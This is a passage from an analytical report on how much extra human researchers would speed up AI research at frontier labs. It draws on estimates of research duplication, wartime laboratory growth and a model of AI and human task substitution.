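Forecasts of AI progress often take a value for λ from other research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use 0.75, from a study of research productivity by Bloom and colleagues. At that value, a hundredfold increase in research effort over a year is like speeding up research about 30 times. They also cite evidence from Jones and Williams that λ is above 0.5. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses λ for a single AI company, but assumes only that it is at most 1.

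Direct estimates of λ are very uncertain. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fitted the equation to US productivity and the estimated number of American researchers from 1948 to 2014. Its best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. It could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers made no difference.

If each improvement takes more researchers than the last, the cause could be duplicated effort (a low λ) or harder ideas (a high β). The two are hard to separate because productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. When technology and research input both grow at steady rates, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β. Bloom and colleagues' data give a β of 3.1 if λ is 1, and of 2.4 if λ is 0.75. Erdil and colleagues calculated that 67 years of data were worth only about three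 independent observations for separating λ from β.

Erdil and colleagues got a more precise figure from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose contributors test changes on a shared network of computers. They compared the number of tests completed each day with 255 measurements of the program's efficiency, and estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. Stockfish is at least software, but the estimate measures input in tests rather than people. Contributors may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, which would distort the result. For computer vision, which is closer to the work of a frontier lab, they had so little data that their 90% interval ran from 0.29 to 6.02.

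Older studies mostly give lower values. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates from 0.10 to 0.56, many of them based on patents. The ones from a 1988 study by Hall and colleagues, which run from 0.23 to 0.32, allow for lasting differences between firms, so they come closer than most to showing what happens when one company expands its research. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many published estimates and found an average of around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research input by labour, the relevant measure for hiring.

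These low values probably exaggerate the loss. Patents miss many improvements, and part of any extra research spending goes to higher pay. Errors in measuring research input also tend to push the estimates toward zero.

Some of the apparent duplication may be a fall in average ability. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the most able people go into research first, so average ability falls as the profession grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse say this explains about half of the apparent duplication. They conclude that λ should be closer to 1 for AI researchers, since extra copies of a model are no less able than the first. New human recruits may well be less able, but a forecast that already adjusts for their lower skill should use a higher λ to avoid counting the same loss twice.

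The table shows what different values of λ would mean for a lab.

| λ | Where the value comes from | Pace with 50% more research input | Pace with twice the input | Input needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No duplication | 1.50× | 2.00× | 2× |
| 0.75 | Used by MacAskill and Moorhouse | 1.36× | 1.68× | 2.5× |
| 0.5 | Lower limit suggested by Jones and Williams | 1.22× | 1.41× | 4× |
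| 0.39 | Computer chess, Erdil and colleagues | 1.17× | 1.31× | 5.9× |
| 0.3 | Near the top of Hall and colleagues' range | 1.13× | 1.23× | 10× |
| 0.2 | Average in Sequeira and Neves | 1.08× | 1.15× | 32× |

In the earlier example, a lab with 1,000 researchers added 500 and did 22% more research work in the first year. If ideas did not get harder to find over that year, its progress would rise by about 16% with a λ of 0.75, 10% with a λ of 0.5 and 6% with a λ of 0.3.

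Managers can stop people from repeating experiments within their own lab, but not across rival labs. So if all the labs expanded at once, the field would probably gain less per extra researcher than a single lab would gain by expanding alone.

### Steps that have to happen in order

The equation puts no upper limit on the pace of progress. With a λ of 0.5, a lab with 10,000 times the research input could do research 100 times faster. Trammell considers this implausible, and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, put it in place and test it, probably several times.

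Trammell proposes a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. The ceiling depends on "parallelization technology", Trammell's term for the tools and methods that let people or AI agents divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Extra researchers speed up progress until the field reaches the ceiling, after which adding more has no effect unless the tools improve. Anthropic's system for running teams of AI agents is one such tool, because it lets a single project use more computing power at once.

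Many steps in AI research have to be done in sequence. If an experiment takes two weeks and the choice of the next one depends on the result, a team can do 13 rounds in six months. More researchers could try more variations in each round, but they couldn't fit in more rounds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies similar reasoning to successive generations of AI. If each improvement needs some minimum amount of time, progress can't accelerate beyond a certain rate.

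A limit on parallel work could decide how much a lab gains from millions of AI researchers, yet make little difference to a lab that goes from 1,000 human researchers to 2,000. A calculation in MacAskill and Moorhouse, which they credit to Trammell, illustrates the difference. They replace the power of research effort in the equation with its logarithm, so that each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the pace of progress. They choose the units so that a small increase in effort has the same effect as it would with a λ of 0.75. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress about 13 times as fast, compared with nearly 180,000 times as fast under the original equation. A doubling of effort makes progress 1.52 times as fast, compared with 1.68 times under the original equation.

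Trammell thinks a shortage of research effort has usually held back technology more in the past than the difficulty of dividing the work. AI agents could reverse this in a lab where they already run as many useful experiments at once as the lab's tools allow. More people with ideas for experiments would not help such a lab much, but people who choose better experiments would, because the lab would learn more from each round.

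Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time. The problem could be improving the training efficiency of NanoGPT, a simple program for building small language models. Every group would start from the same point, so if larger groups got less done per agent, harder ideas could not be the reason. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat work, and whether better tools raise that size.

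This would avoid the flaw in the historical data, but the result might not apply to people. Copies of one model produce more similar ideas than a group of people does, so they might duplicate more of each other's work. Much of the work that AI leaves to humans also lacks the clear measure of success that NanoGPT has.

### Evidence from large and small teams

Team size may change the kind of research people do as well as the amount. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They scored each from −1 to 1 on how much it disrupted earlier work. A paper scores close to 1 if later papers cite it without citing its sources, which suggests it started something new. It scores close to −1 if later papers cite it together with its sources, which suggests it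 developed an existing idea.

As teams grew from one person to 50, their papers fell by 70 percentile points on this measure, their patents by 30 and their software by 50. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so it does not simply reflect who prefers to work in small groups.

A frontier lab can build a large workforce from small teams. It may also gain more from developing known methods than from disrupting them, and Wu, Wang and Evans found that large teams were good at developing them. The study's disruption score also has a weakness, because a paper that cites many sources is less likely to score highly. Still, the study gives labs some reason to put recruits into new teams instead of enlarging old ones.

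In *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) studied 58 open-source software projects with more than 30,000 contributors in total. They found that the average contributor produced less as teams grew, and linked this to the effort of coordinating changes to shared code. But large projects may also attract more occasional contributors, which would lower the average even if nobody worked more slowly. This effect would matter less in a lab with full-time staff.

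### The cost of growing quickly

All these losses depend on how large a lab is. Growing quickly causes a further problem, which Penrose (1959) explained in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm*. Managers who have worked together have knowledge of their company and one another that no outsider can bring. The company needs these managers to plan an expansion and find a place in it for new people, so the number of such managers limits how much the company can grow in a given period. Newcomers gain the same experience in time and can help with the next expansion, so in Penrose's account the limit applies to a company's rate of growth but not to its eventual size.

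At a frontier lab, the managers in shortest supply are probably those who decide what a research group should work on. Suppose a lab has 100 of them, each leading ten researchers, and each can prepare one new leader a year. After three months it would have 125 leaders. If it had also added 500 researchers, each leader would have 12, which seems manageable. If it had doubled the number of researchers to 2,000, each leader would have 16. The lab could keep groups small by promoting untested leaders, but it would then be relying on the inexperienced judgement it was trying to avoid.

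*Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) calls what is lost by hurrying "time compression diseconomies". Its example is business students, who would not learn as much in one year as in two, even with twice the effort. It makes the same point about research, where spending at a steady rate produces more know-how than spending at twice that rate for half as long.

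The duplication parameter, λ, gives a rough estimate of this loss. Doubling the research input for half the time yields 84% as much progress if λ is 0.75, and 71% if it is 0.5. To fit a year's progress into three months, a lab would need about six times its usual research input if λ is 0.75, or 1.6 times as much labour in total. If λ is 0.5, it would need 16 times its usual input, or four times as much labour in total. A rich lab in a fast takeoff might accept that much waste to save nine months, but it would have trouble finding the people.

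### Separate teams with separate ideas

A lab can avoid some of these losses by giving each new team its own idea. Teams working on different problems have little to discuss until one of them has a result, and they are unlikely to repeat one another's experiments.

A lab gains more from adding teams if it can use every success. Suppose each team has a one in ten chance of finding a useful improvement. Doubling the number of teams from ten to 20 doubles the expected number of improvements from one to two. But if the teams are all trying to solve the same problem and the lab needs only one solution, the chance of getting it rises from 65% to 88%, an increase of about a third.

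New people may add more variety than new copies of an AI model. Trammell observes that copies of a current model have very similar biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. A lab that runs thousands of copies of the same model could therefore gain from hiring people who approach problems differently. Trammell expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually, which would reduce this advantage of hiring people.

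The extra ideas a lab pursues as it grows may not be as good as the first ones, since a sensible lab will already be pursuing those it thinks most promising. And if a lab doubles the number of teams but the same few people still decide which results go into the next large model, finished results may wait longer to be used.

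## How fast have research organisations grown in past emergencies?

Few research organisations have tried to double their staff within months in peacetime, but several did during the Second World War. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed radar, Los Alamos designed the atomic bomb, and Bletchley Park in England broke enemy ciphers. Averaged over the war, their staffs doubled every eight to ten months, about as fast as Anthropic's staff has grown recently. They grew faster than this for shorter periods, but many of the people they added were technicians, machine operators and clerks.

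### The Radiation Laboratory

In September 1940, British scientists showed American colleagues the cavity magnetron, a source of radio waves that allowed accurate radar to fit in an aircraft. The US government set up a laboratory at MIT to exploit it. According to the American Institute of Physics, the laboratory grew from 30 physicists to almost 3,900 people by late 1945. At its peak that August, 1,189 of its 3,897 employees (31%) were scientists or engineers.

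The MIT Radiation Laboratory's first 30 staff were at work by mid-December 1940. The best figure for the middle of the war comes from a weak source, Safekipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory*, which gives a staff of over 1,000 by the end of 1942. If that is right, the laboratory's staff grew about 5.6-fold a year for two years, then about 1.7-fold a year until the war ended.

Ernest Lawrence, a Berkeley physicist, turned down the director's job but used his contacts to find recruits. In late October 1940, about 600 scientists came to Boston for a nuclear physics conference. The laboratory's founders invited about two dozen of them to lunch, had them sign secrecy agreements and told them about the project. The staff held their first meeting twelve days later. Most knew little about radar, but many had built particle accelerators, which used similar electronics.

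On 4 January 1941, less than two months after that meeting, a test radar on an MIT roof detected the Boston skyline. So a few dozen physicists had shown that the idea worked before the laboratory expanded. Turning prototypes into weapons took much longer. The laboratory demonstrated automatic tracking for anti-aircraft guns in May 1941, but gunners in Britain did not use the resulting radar against German flying bombs until 1944. Manufacturers had to learn the new techniques and often re-engineer the designs.

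### Los Alamos

*Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official account of Los Alamos, reports that its working population doubled about every nine months on average. By May 1945 it had reached 2,231, including 1,109 civilians and 1,055 soldiers from the Special Engineer Detachment, an army unit for people with technical skills. Scientists were the largest group among the civilians, and technicians were the largest among the soldiers. Of the soldiers, 29% had degrees.

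The laboratory probably grew fastest in its first full year. Monthly pay for salaried staff rose 3.2-fold, from about $50,000 in June 1943 to $160,000 in June 1944. Pay rises probably explain little of this, because the laboratory had no approved system for granting them until February 1944. Payroll is a poor guide to later growth, because the army paid the soldiers who worked there.

The town's population is also a poor guide, because it included families, builders and military police. *Manhattan District History*, a companion volume on the project's nonscientific side, reports 5,675 residents at the end of 1944 (Truslow, 1973). That was two and a half times the laboratory's staff five months later.

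*Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory, says the first atomic explosion came 28 months after the first scientists arrived there. The Department of Energy's *Basic Research at Los Alamos* says these scientists spent part of the first few months in briefings on nuclear physics.

An episode late in the project is a closer parallel to hiring in a fast takeoff. In summer 1944, measurements showed that the laboratory's main bomb design, which fired one piece of nuclear material into another, would not work with plutonium. The laboratory created two new divisions to develop implosion, which uses explosives to compress the plutonium, and tested an implosion bomb eleven months later.

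Many of the people for this work were chemists and physicists who moved over from the abandoned design, or recruits from other sites in the atomic bomb project. In November, Los Alamos arranged to work with a rocket group at the California Institute of Technology, which had almost finished its own research and had its own laboratories and purchasing staff. Even so, Hawkins and colleagues report that by spring 1945 the two groups did not understand each other's responsibilities and needed a better way to exchange information. The episode shows that a reorganised laboratory can get a decisive result within a year, but Los Alamos had already been studying implosion for more than a year, and many of the newcomers had relevant experience.

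### Bletchley Park

Britain's codebreaking agency grew from about 130 staff in 1939 (History Hit, *The Codebreakers*, 2018) to 8,955 by January 1945 (Smith, *Bletchley Park and Big Science*, 2021), or about 2.2-fold a year.

Only a small share of these people broke codes. Hut 6, which worked on German army and air force Enigma ciphers, had about 450 staff in September 1943, according to Spartacus Educational's *Bletchley Park*. That figure is about 5% of the agency's total in January 1945, and it probably included clerks.

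The agency had traditionally recruited linguists, historians and classicists from universities, and began recruiting mathematicians in 1929. It relied heavily on personal recommendations. For example, the physicist Patrick Blackett played an important part in recruiting the mathematician Max Newman, according to Churchill College, Cambridge's *Cambridge Alumni for Codebreakers event 2022* (2022).

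The main technical advance came well before the largest increase in staff. Alan Turing began designing the bombe, a machine to attack Enigma, when the war broke out, and the first one arrived in May 1940. But in late summer 1941 the agency still had only about six bombes and was short of support staff. That October, four leading codebreakers complained directly to Winston Churchill, the prime minister, who ordered that they get all they wanted "on extreme priority". A reply of 18 November in The National Archives' *Record revealed* says that the need for labour was already being met very rapidly.

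Wrens, members of the women's naval service, operated most of the bombes. Smith reports that their number rose from 159 in March 1942 to 613 that December and 1,874 a year later. Each bombe needed ten operators to run around the clock, so the 200 the agency had by 1945 needed about 2,000. These recruits greatly increased the output of a method that a small group had already invented.

### How the growth rates compare

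The table gives average growth over each period. A few rows use another measure in place of total staff, and the figures for today's labs come from the headcounts discussed earlier.

| Organisation and period | What grew | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation Laboratory, December 1940 to December 1942 | Staff, 30 to about 1,000 | 2.4× | 5.6× | 5 months |
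| Radiation Laboratory, December 1942 to August 1945 | Staff, about 1,000 to 3,897 | 1.3× | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Radiation Laboratory, December 1940 to August 1945 | Scientists and engineers, 30 to 1,189 | 1.5× | 2.2× | 11 months |
| Los Alamos, June 1943 to June 1944 | Monthly salaries, $50,000 to $160,000 | 1.8× | 3.2× | 7 months |
| Los Alamos, 1943 to 1945 | Staff, reaching 2,231 | 1.6× | 2.5× | 9 months |
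| Bletchley Park, March to December 1942 | Wrens, 159 to 613 | 2.3× | 5.5× | 5 months |
| Bletchley Park, 1939 to January 1945 | Staff, 130 to 8,955 | 1.5× | 2.2× | 10 months |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Staff, 85 to 300 | 1.9× | 3.5× | 7 months |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 to September 2026 | Staff, 940 to 5,300 | 1.6× | 2.7× | 8 months |
| OpenAI, 2025 estimates | Staff | 1.3–1.4× | 1.7–2.0× | 12–16 months |
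| Google DeepMind, 2025 estimates | Staff | 1.2× | 1.4× | 25 months |

The wartime organisations with the highest growth rates started very small. The Radiation Laboratory grew 33-fold in two years by adding only about 40 people a month. After 1942 it added about 90 a month, and Bletchley Park averaged about 140 a month over the war. Anthropic has recently added more than either, at about 290 a month.

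The numbers are much smaller for scientists alone. The Radiation Laboratory's staff of scientists and engineers grew by an average of about 21 a month. On the cautious estimate used earlier, Anthropic's research staff grew by about 25 a month between the end of 2024 and September 2026. To double from 900 researchers in six months, it would have to add 150 a month, about seven times the Radiation Laboratory's average. The laboratory must have hired faster than that average at times, and it had to replace people who left. A total of 6,215 people worked there during the war.

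### Why they could grow so quickly

Wartime governments had staffing powers that no company has. The armed services supplied 5,599 (63%) of Bletchley Park's staff in January 1945, and the army's Special Engineer Detachment made up 47% of the staff at Los Alamos in May 1945. Many of these people had joined the services or been conscripted, and their superiors decided where they worked. Los Alamos used the detachment to keep young scientists whom the army had drafted.

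Universities also let staff leave temporarily for wartime research. The Radiation Laboratory drew people from 69 academic institutions, many of them on leave. Los Alamos paid academics at their old rate, adjusted for a twelve-month year, and timed some contracts to end when a new academic year began. These arrangements made it easier for academics to accept a job that might last only a year or two. When the Radiation Laboratory closed in December 1945, most of its staff returned to academia, according to its successor, MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

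MIT and Bletchley Park used basic buildings rather than wait for better ones. MIT put up timber buildings, including one that architects designed in a day, and Bletchley Park used prefabricated huts. Most of the Radiation Laboratory's staff could find their own homes because it was in a city, but Los Alamos was on an isolated mesa and had to house its staff. Hawkins and colleagues say the housing shortage there constantly hampered recruitment. Los Alamos twice had to put people in a lodge fourteen miles away.

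New staff could learn much of the supporting work quickly. At the Radiation Laboratory's peak, about 70% of its employees were not scientists or engineers, and it trained many women as technicians and mechanics to replace men who had been drafted. Bletchley Park's managers organised some machine work like a factory production line. An operator could probably learn one of these jobs in weeks, whereas a codebreaker needed years of education and often a rare talent.

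### What slowed them down

Security checks delayed new staff at Los Alamos, especially in the first months. In September 1943, the laboratory began letting existing members vouch for the loyalty of others when formal clearance was too slow. Secrecy also prevented staff from visiting universities to recruit, so the laboratory had to rely on a dean from Brown University and an official who kept a national list of scientists.

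Inside the laboratory, everyone with a scientific degree or similar training could attend a weekly meeting on its problems and progress, which presumably helped newcomers learn what mattered. Communication with other sites was much worse. For months, the laboratory could not get reliable estimates of when it would receive uranium and plutonium. Its governing board warned that this made scheduling impossible and would certainly cause delays. Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, was not allowed to visit the uranium plants until November 1943. Secrecy between departments at a frontier lab could cause similar delays.

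Administration often failed to keep up with growth. Los Alamos waited about a year for approval of its salary policy. Its equipment orders rose sharply in 1945, but the purchasing offices had added no buyers since January 1944. At Bletchley Park, disputes over machines and staff contributed to the removal of the agency's head in February 1942. The military draft also threatened war research. In spring 1944, a state official demanded 50 men from MIT's Radiation Laboratory, and the head of MIT had to appeal to the War Department.

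### Are today's labs in a similar position?

The Radiation Laboratory started more than a year before the US entered the war, when most university physicists were still doing peacetime research that they could put aside. Los Alamos started in 1943, when most of the people it wanted already had important war work, and recruiting was extremely difficult, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, says that Los Alamos was particularly short of physicists. Some of the people it hired came from the Radiation Laboratory. Kenneth Bainbridge, Luis Alvarez, Edwin McMillan and Norman Ramsey all joined the radar project in 1940 and later held senior posts at Los Alamos.

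Today's labs are closer to the position of Los Alamos, because they already employ many of the best people. A former member of the Radiation Laboratory recalled that more than 20% of US physicists had at one time worked in its main timber building. The three largest frontier labs already have the equivalent of 15% to 35% of the reviewers at NeurIPS. These rough figures suggest that AI companies have already recruited about as large a share of their field as the radar project did in wartime. Los Alamos could ask a rival project to release someone for the sake of the war, whereas OpenAI has no reason to release researchers to Anthropic.

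Frontier AI labs have much more money than the wartime labs had. Federal research contracts for the Radiation Laboratory came to about $1.5 billion in today's money over five years, half of what Anthropic spent on staff in the first six months of 2026. Until 1945, Los Alamos could not normally raise any salary above $400 a month. A frontier lab can make a large offer the same day, and its new staff usually need no government clearance. But if every lab makes large offers, much of the money will raise pay without adding researchers.

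Frontier labs also face a different shortage from Los Alamos, which had most trouble finding junior scientists and skilled technicians. Los Alamos needed few senior scientists, its staff usually knew them already, and many were eager to come. AI now does more of the junior work, so a frontier lab needs more senior scientists, who were the smallest group in the wartime projects.

AI can also take over much of the supporting work. A lab with enough chips can start thousands of agents within minutes, without housing them or training each one separately, and could then use its recruiters and training time for researchers. But the wartime organisations grew fastest where they could add people for routine tasks, and a lab that leaves those tasks to AI has little reason to hire people for them. For the researchers it still needs, the 2.2-fold yearly growth of the Radiation Laboratory's scientists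 is a better guide than the 5.5-fold growth of Bletchley Park's machine operators.

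## How much would extra researchers speed up research that AI mostly does?

A lab that grew as fast as the Radiation Laboratory's scientific staff would have about twice as many researchers after a year. In a growth model with plausible numbers where AI does most of the research, doubling a lab's researchers raises its research capacity by about 23%, while halving the share of work that AI can't do raises it by 34%. The gain from hiring is smaller if the new researchers have to share the existing chips for their experiments.

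### A model with people and AI

Tadepalli's model, which gave the growth rates used earlier, divides AI research into many tasks, all of which a lab needs done. AI can do a share α of these tasks, and only humans can do the remaining 1 − α. The lab has L researchers, who can do any task, and AI labour equivalent to X researchers. If L is 1 and X is 100, AI can supply a hundred times as much work as the staff, but only on the tasks it can do.

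People and AI can replace each other on any one of those tasks. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one task can replace another. In the model, σ is below 1, so a lab that neglects one task can only partly make up for it by doing more of another.

The lab divides its labour so as to get the most research done, and Tadepalli calls that maximum its research capacity, R. When AI labour is plentiful, people do only the human-only tasks and AI does all the others. Capacity is then

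R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The first term in the brackets covers AI's tasks and the second covers the human-only ones. Because σ is below 1, the exponent on X is negative, so the first term shrinks toward zero as AI labour grows. If AI labour were unlimited, only the second term would be left, and capacity would stop rising at

L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

When σ is 0, this ceiling is L/(1−α), the same limit as Amdahl's law. A higher σ raises the ceiling, because the lab can partly make up for too little human work by doing the automated work more thoroughly.

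The longer formula stops applying when α exceeds X/(L+X). The lab then has so little AI labour per automated task that some people go back to helping with those tasks, and capacity is L + X.

### Hiring compared with further automation

Suppose L = 1 represents a lab's present researchers, X = 100, α = 0.9 and σ = 0.61. Capacity is then about 68 times what the researchers could do without AI. This is less than the total labour available, 101, because each automated task gets about 11 times as much labour as each human-only task.

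Three months of hiring at the recent rate, which adds 24% to the workforce, would raise capacity by 7%. Doubling the number of researchers would raise it by 23%. If AI instead learned to do half of the remaining human-only work, capacity would rise by 34%. The table gives the same comparison for other amounts of AI labour and values of σ, always starting from a human-only share of 10%.

| AI labour (X) | σ | Capacity | 24% more researchers | Twice the researchers | Half the human-only share |
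|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 11 | +2% | +9% | No gain |
| 100 | 0.61 | 68 | +7% | +23% | +34% |
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 207 | +16% | +56% | 2.5× |
| Unlimited | 0.61 | 367 | +24% | 2× | 5.9× |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | +24% | 2× | 2× |
| 100 | 0.83 | 82 | +3% | +11% | +16% |

As with Amdahl's law, hiring raises capacity most when AI labour is abundant. At the ceiling, capacity rises in proportion to the number of researchers. Further automation helps even more in that case. Halving the share of tasks that only humans can do lets the same researchers concentrate on half as many tasks, which would double capacity even with a σ of 0. With a σ of 0.61, capacity would rise 5.9-fold, because the lab also gains from having AI do a larger part of the research.

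The order reverses when AI labour is scarce. With an X of 10, the lab already has about as much AI labour as it needs to balance its tasks, so teaching AI to do more of them only spreads the same labour more thinly. Extra researchers help a little because they add labour.

It is hard to tell which row describes a lab today. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reported that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reported that the figure had reached 5.7 by November. At that ratio, if an agent's day were worth a researcher's and AI could do 90% of the work, OpenAI would be short of AI labour, and doubling its researchers would speed up its research by about 15%. But the ratio doesn't measure how much useful work an agent does in a day. At Anthropic, agents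 already spend much of their time waiting for people, which suggests that human attention is scarcer there than the ratio implies.

AI labour could soon be far more plentiful. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI reached expert level at this research and cost no more to run than today's systems, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers on its chips. A lab with a few thousand staff would then have at least hundreds of AI researchers for each human one.

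The value of σ matters as much as the amount of AI labour, and nobody has measured it for AI research. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy. Similar models use values between 0.5 and 0.67, based on how easily machines replace workers across whole economies. Choosing experiments may be harder to automate than the average factory job. If so, σ would be lower for AI research, and hiring would be worth more.

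Progress would speed up by less than any of these gains in capacity, because some effort would be duplicated. With a λ of 0.5, a 23% increase in capacity would speed up progress by about 11%. These capacity gains also apply only once the new staff are fully trained.

### Can hiring keep up with automation?

In the example with an X of 100, a lab would have to triple its researchers to gain as much as it would from halving the human-only share. Tripling them would take about 15 months at the recent rate of growth. At the ceiling, the lab would need 5.9 times as many researchers, which would take about two years at the same rate.

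Automation could reach that point much sooner. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of AI's time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November, the human-only share halves in less than three months. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, halving would take about seven months. In that time, hiring at the recent rate would add 16% to capacity, while automation would add 34%.

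AI also does more work per unit of computing power over time, about 26% more after three months on Tadepalli's central estimate. In the example, this alone would add 16% to capacity, more than twice as much as three months of hiring.

But the estimate of how fast the human-only share falls is weak. It rests on how long people took to complete tasks in METR's test suite, and only 15 of the tasks used were longer than four hours. It also assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. An experienced researcher might need only an hour to see that a line of work is going nowhere, and under this assumption that hour would have been automated long ago. If AI lacks that kind of judgement, the human-only share could fall much more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

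### If automation stalls

If AI keeps getting cheaper to run but can still do only 90% of the tasks, AI labour becomes abundant and research capacity approaches its ceiling. Each further gain in efficiency adds less, until only more or better researchers can raise capacity much.

Labs would also have to keep hiring. In the equation for progress, ideas become harder to find as technology advances, so a lab with constant research capacity slows down. Tadepalli shows that steady progress requires capacity to grow at a steady rate, proportional to the rate of progress. In the past, the ratio of efficiency growth to labour growth was 1.07. If that ratio held in a stall, halving the growth in the number of researchers from 0.86 to 0.43 log points a year would eventually reduce efficiency improvement from 2.5-fold to 1.6-fold a year.

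A single burst of hiring would speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose a lab near its ceiling, which has been growing and progressing steadily, doubles its researchers overnight and then stops hiring. Under the same equation, its rate of progress jumps, then falls back to the old rate after seven or eight months, for any λ between 0.5 and 1. The lab keeps the discoveries it made in the meantime and stays ahead of where it would have been without the burst.

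A stall would also remove many of the obstacles to hiring. A lab that has to wait two years for the next advance in automation can train people from other fields, wait for visas and let newcomers see how their experiments turn out. Extra researchers are therefore most valuable when a takeoff is not fast. Hiring would help less in a short stall. If AI lacked judgement for six months, say, and then acquired it, people hired at the start would be useful for only the last few of those months.

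### When only some researchers can do the remaining work

Tadepalli objects to older models because they treat all researchers, AI and human, as interchangeable. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model doesn't treat AI and people as interchangeable, since no amount of AI labour can do a human-only task, but it still assumes that any new employee can do such a task as well as any other employee.

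A small change to the example shows how much this matters. Suppose that only one in five of the lab's researchers can do the human-only tasks, and the others can help only with tasks that AI also does. Capacity falls from 68 to about 32. The lab then adds 24% to its staff:

- If all the newcomers can do the human-only work, capacity rises by about 52%.
- If one in five can, it rises by about 13%.
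- If none can, it rises by about 0.1%.

The one-in-five figure is an assumption, but the pattern would hold for any small share, because people who can't do the scarce tasks only add to the large supply of labour that AI already provides. A lab in this position should care much more about whom it hires than how many. It might also gain from identifying existing staff with good judgement and moving them to the work that needs it.

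### Experiment compute

The model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the computing power used for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If a lab doubles its research workforce and nothing else, each researcher can run half as many experiments of a given size, or the same number at half the size.

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, experiments use most of the labs' computing power because testing whether a new algorithm still works in a large model takes a lot of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of released models.

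Chip supply has so far kept pace with staff growth. The same paper estimates that the world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, or 35% every three months. If a lab's computing power grew that fast while its research workforce grew by 24%, each person would have about 9% more computing power after three months. If the lab doubled its researchers in that time, each would have about a third less than at the start.

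AI agents need chips as well. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Some of those chips could have run experiments instead. Agents also make experiments quicker to code, so the lab has more of them waiting to run. The Rundown AI reports that experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but computing power had increased too, so it isn't clear how much of the rise came from agents.

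Better algorithms partly relieve the shortage of computing power. Eth and Davidson point out that algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. This helps less if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues say the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already predict some results from very small models and may get better at it.

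*Resource Democratization* surveyed more than 500 AI researchers, who were more concerned about shortages of talent and data than of computing power. Academic and industry researchers gave mostly similar answers. But presumably few respondents had worked at frontier labs, where each experiment may need far more chips.

### Can more people make up for fewer experiments?

Skilled researchers can save computing power by designing an experiment better or realising it isn't needed. Whether this is enough depends on another elasticity of substitution, between labour and experiment compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and got two opposite answers.

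They collected data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to staff. If labs needed the two in fixed proportions, computing should have taken up a smaller share of their budgets as it got cheaper. Its share grew instead, which suggests that labs were using computing in place of staff. On this reasoning, the estimated elasticity of substitution between the two was 2.58, meaning that each can easily replace the other.

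Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. Experiments close to the size of the largest model became more expensive because the largest models grew faster than computing got cheaper. The labs still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests they could not do without them. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers without extra experiments would add nothing.

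The second version may be closer to how labs work. If raw computing power were the right measure, allowing for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result so much. But the second version uses worse data. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power most labs used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the lab used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-size experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong. It also seems inconsistent with the estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training that year, although the two sources may define research differently.

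Their headcounts include all staff, and they estimated much of the pay data from job advertisements and similar sources. They also assume all labour is of equal quality, so the results can't show whether excellent researchers save more computing power than average ones.

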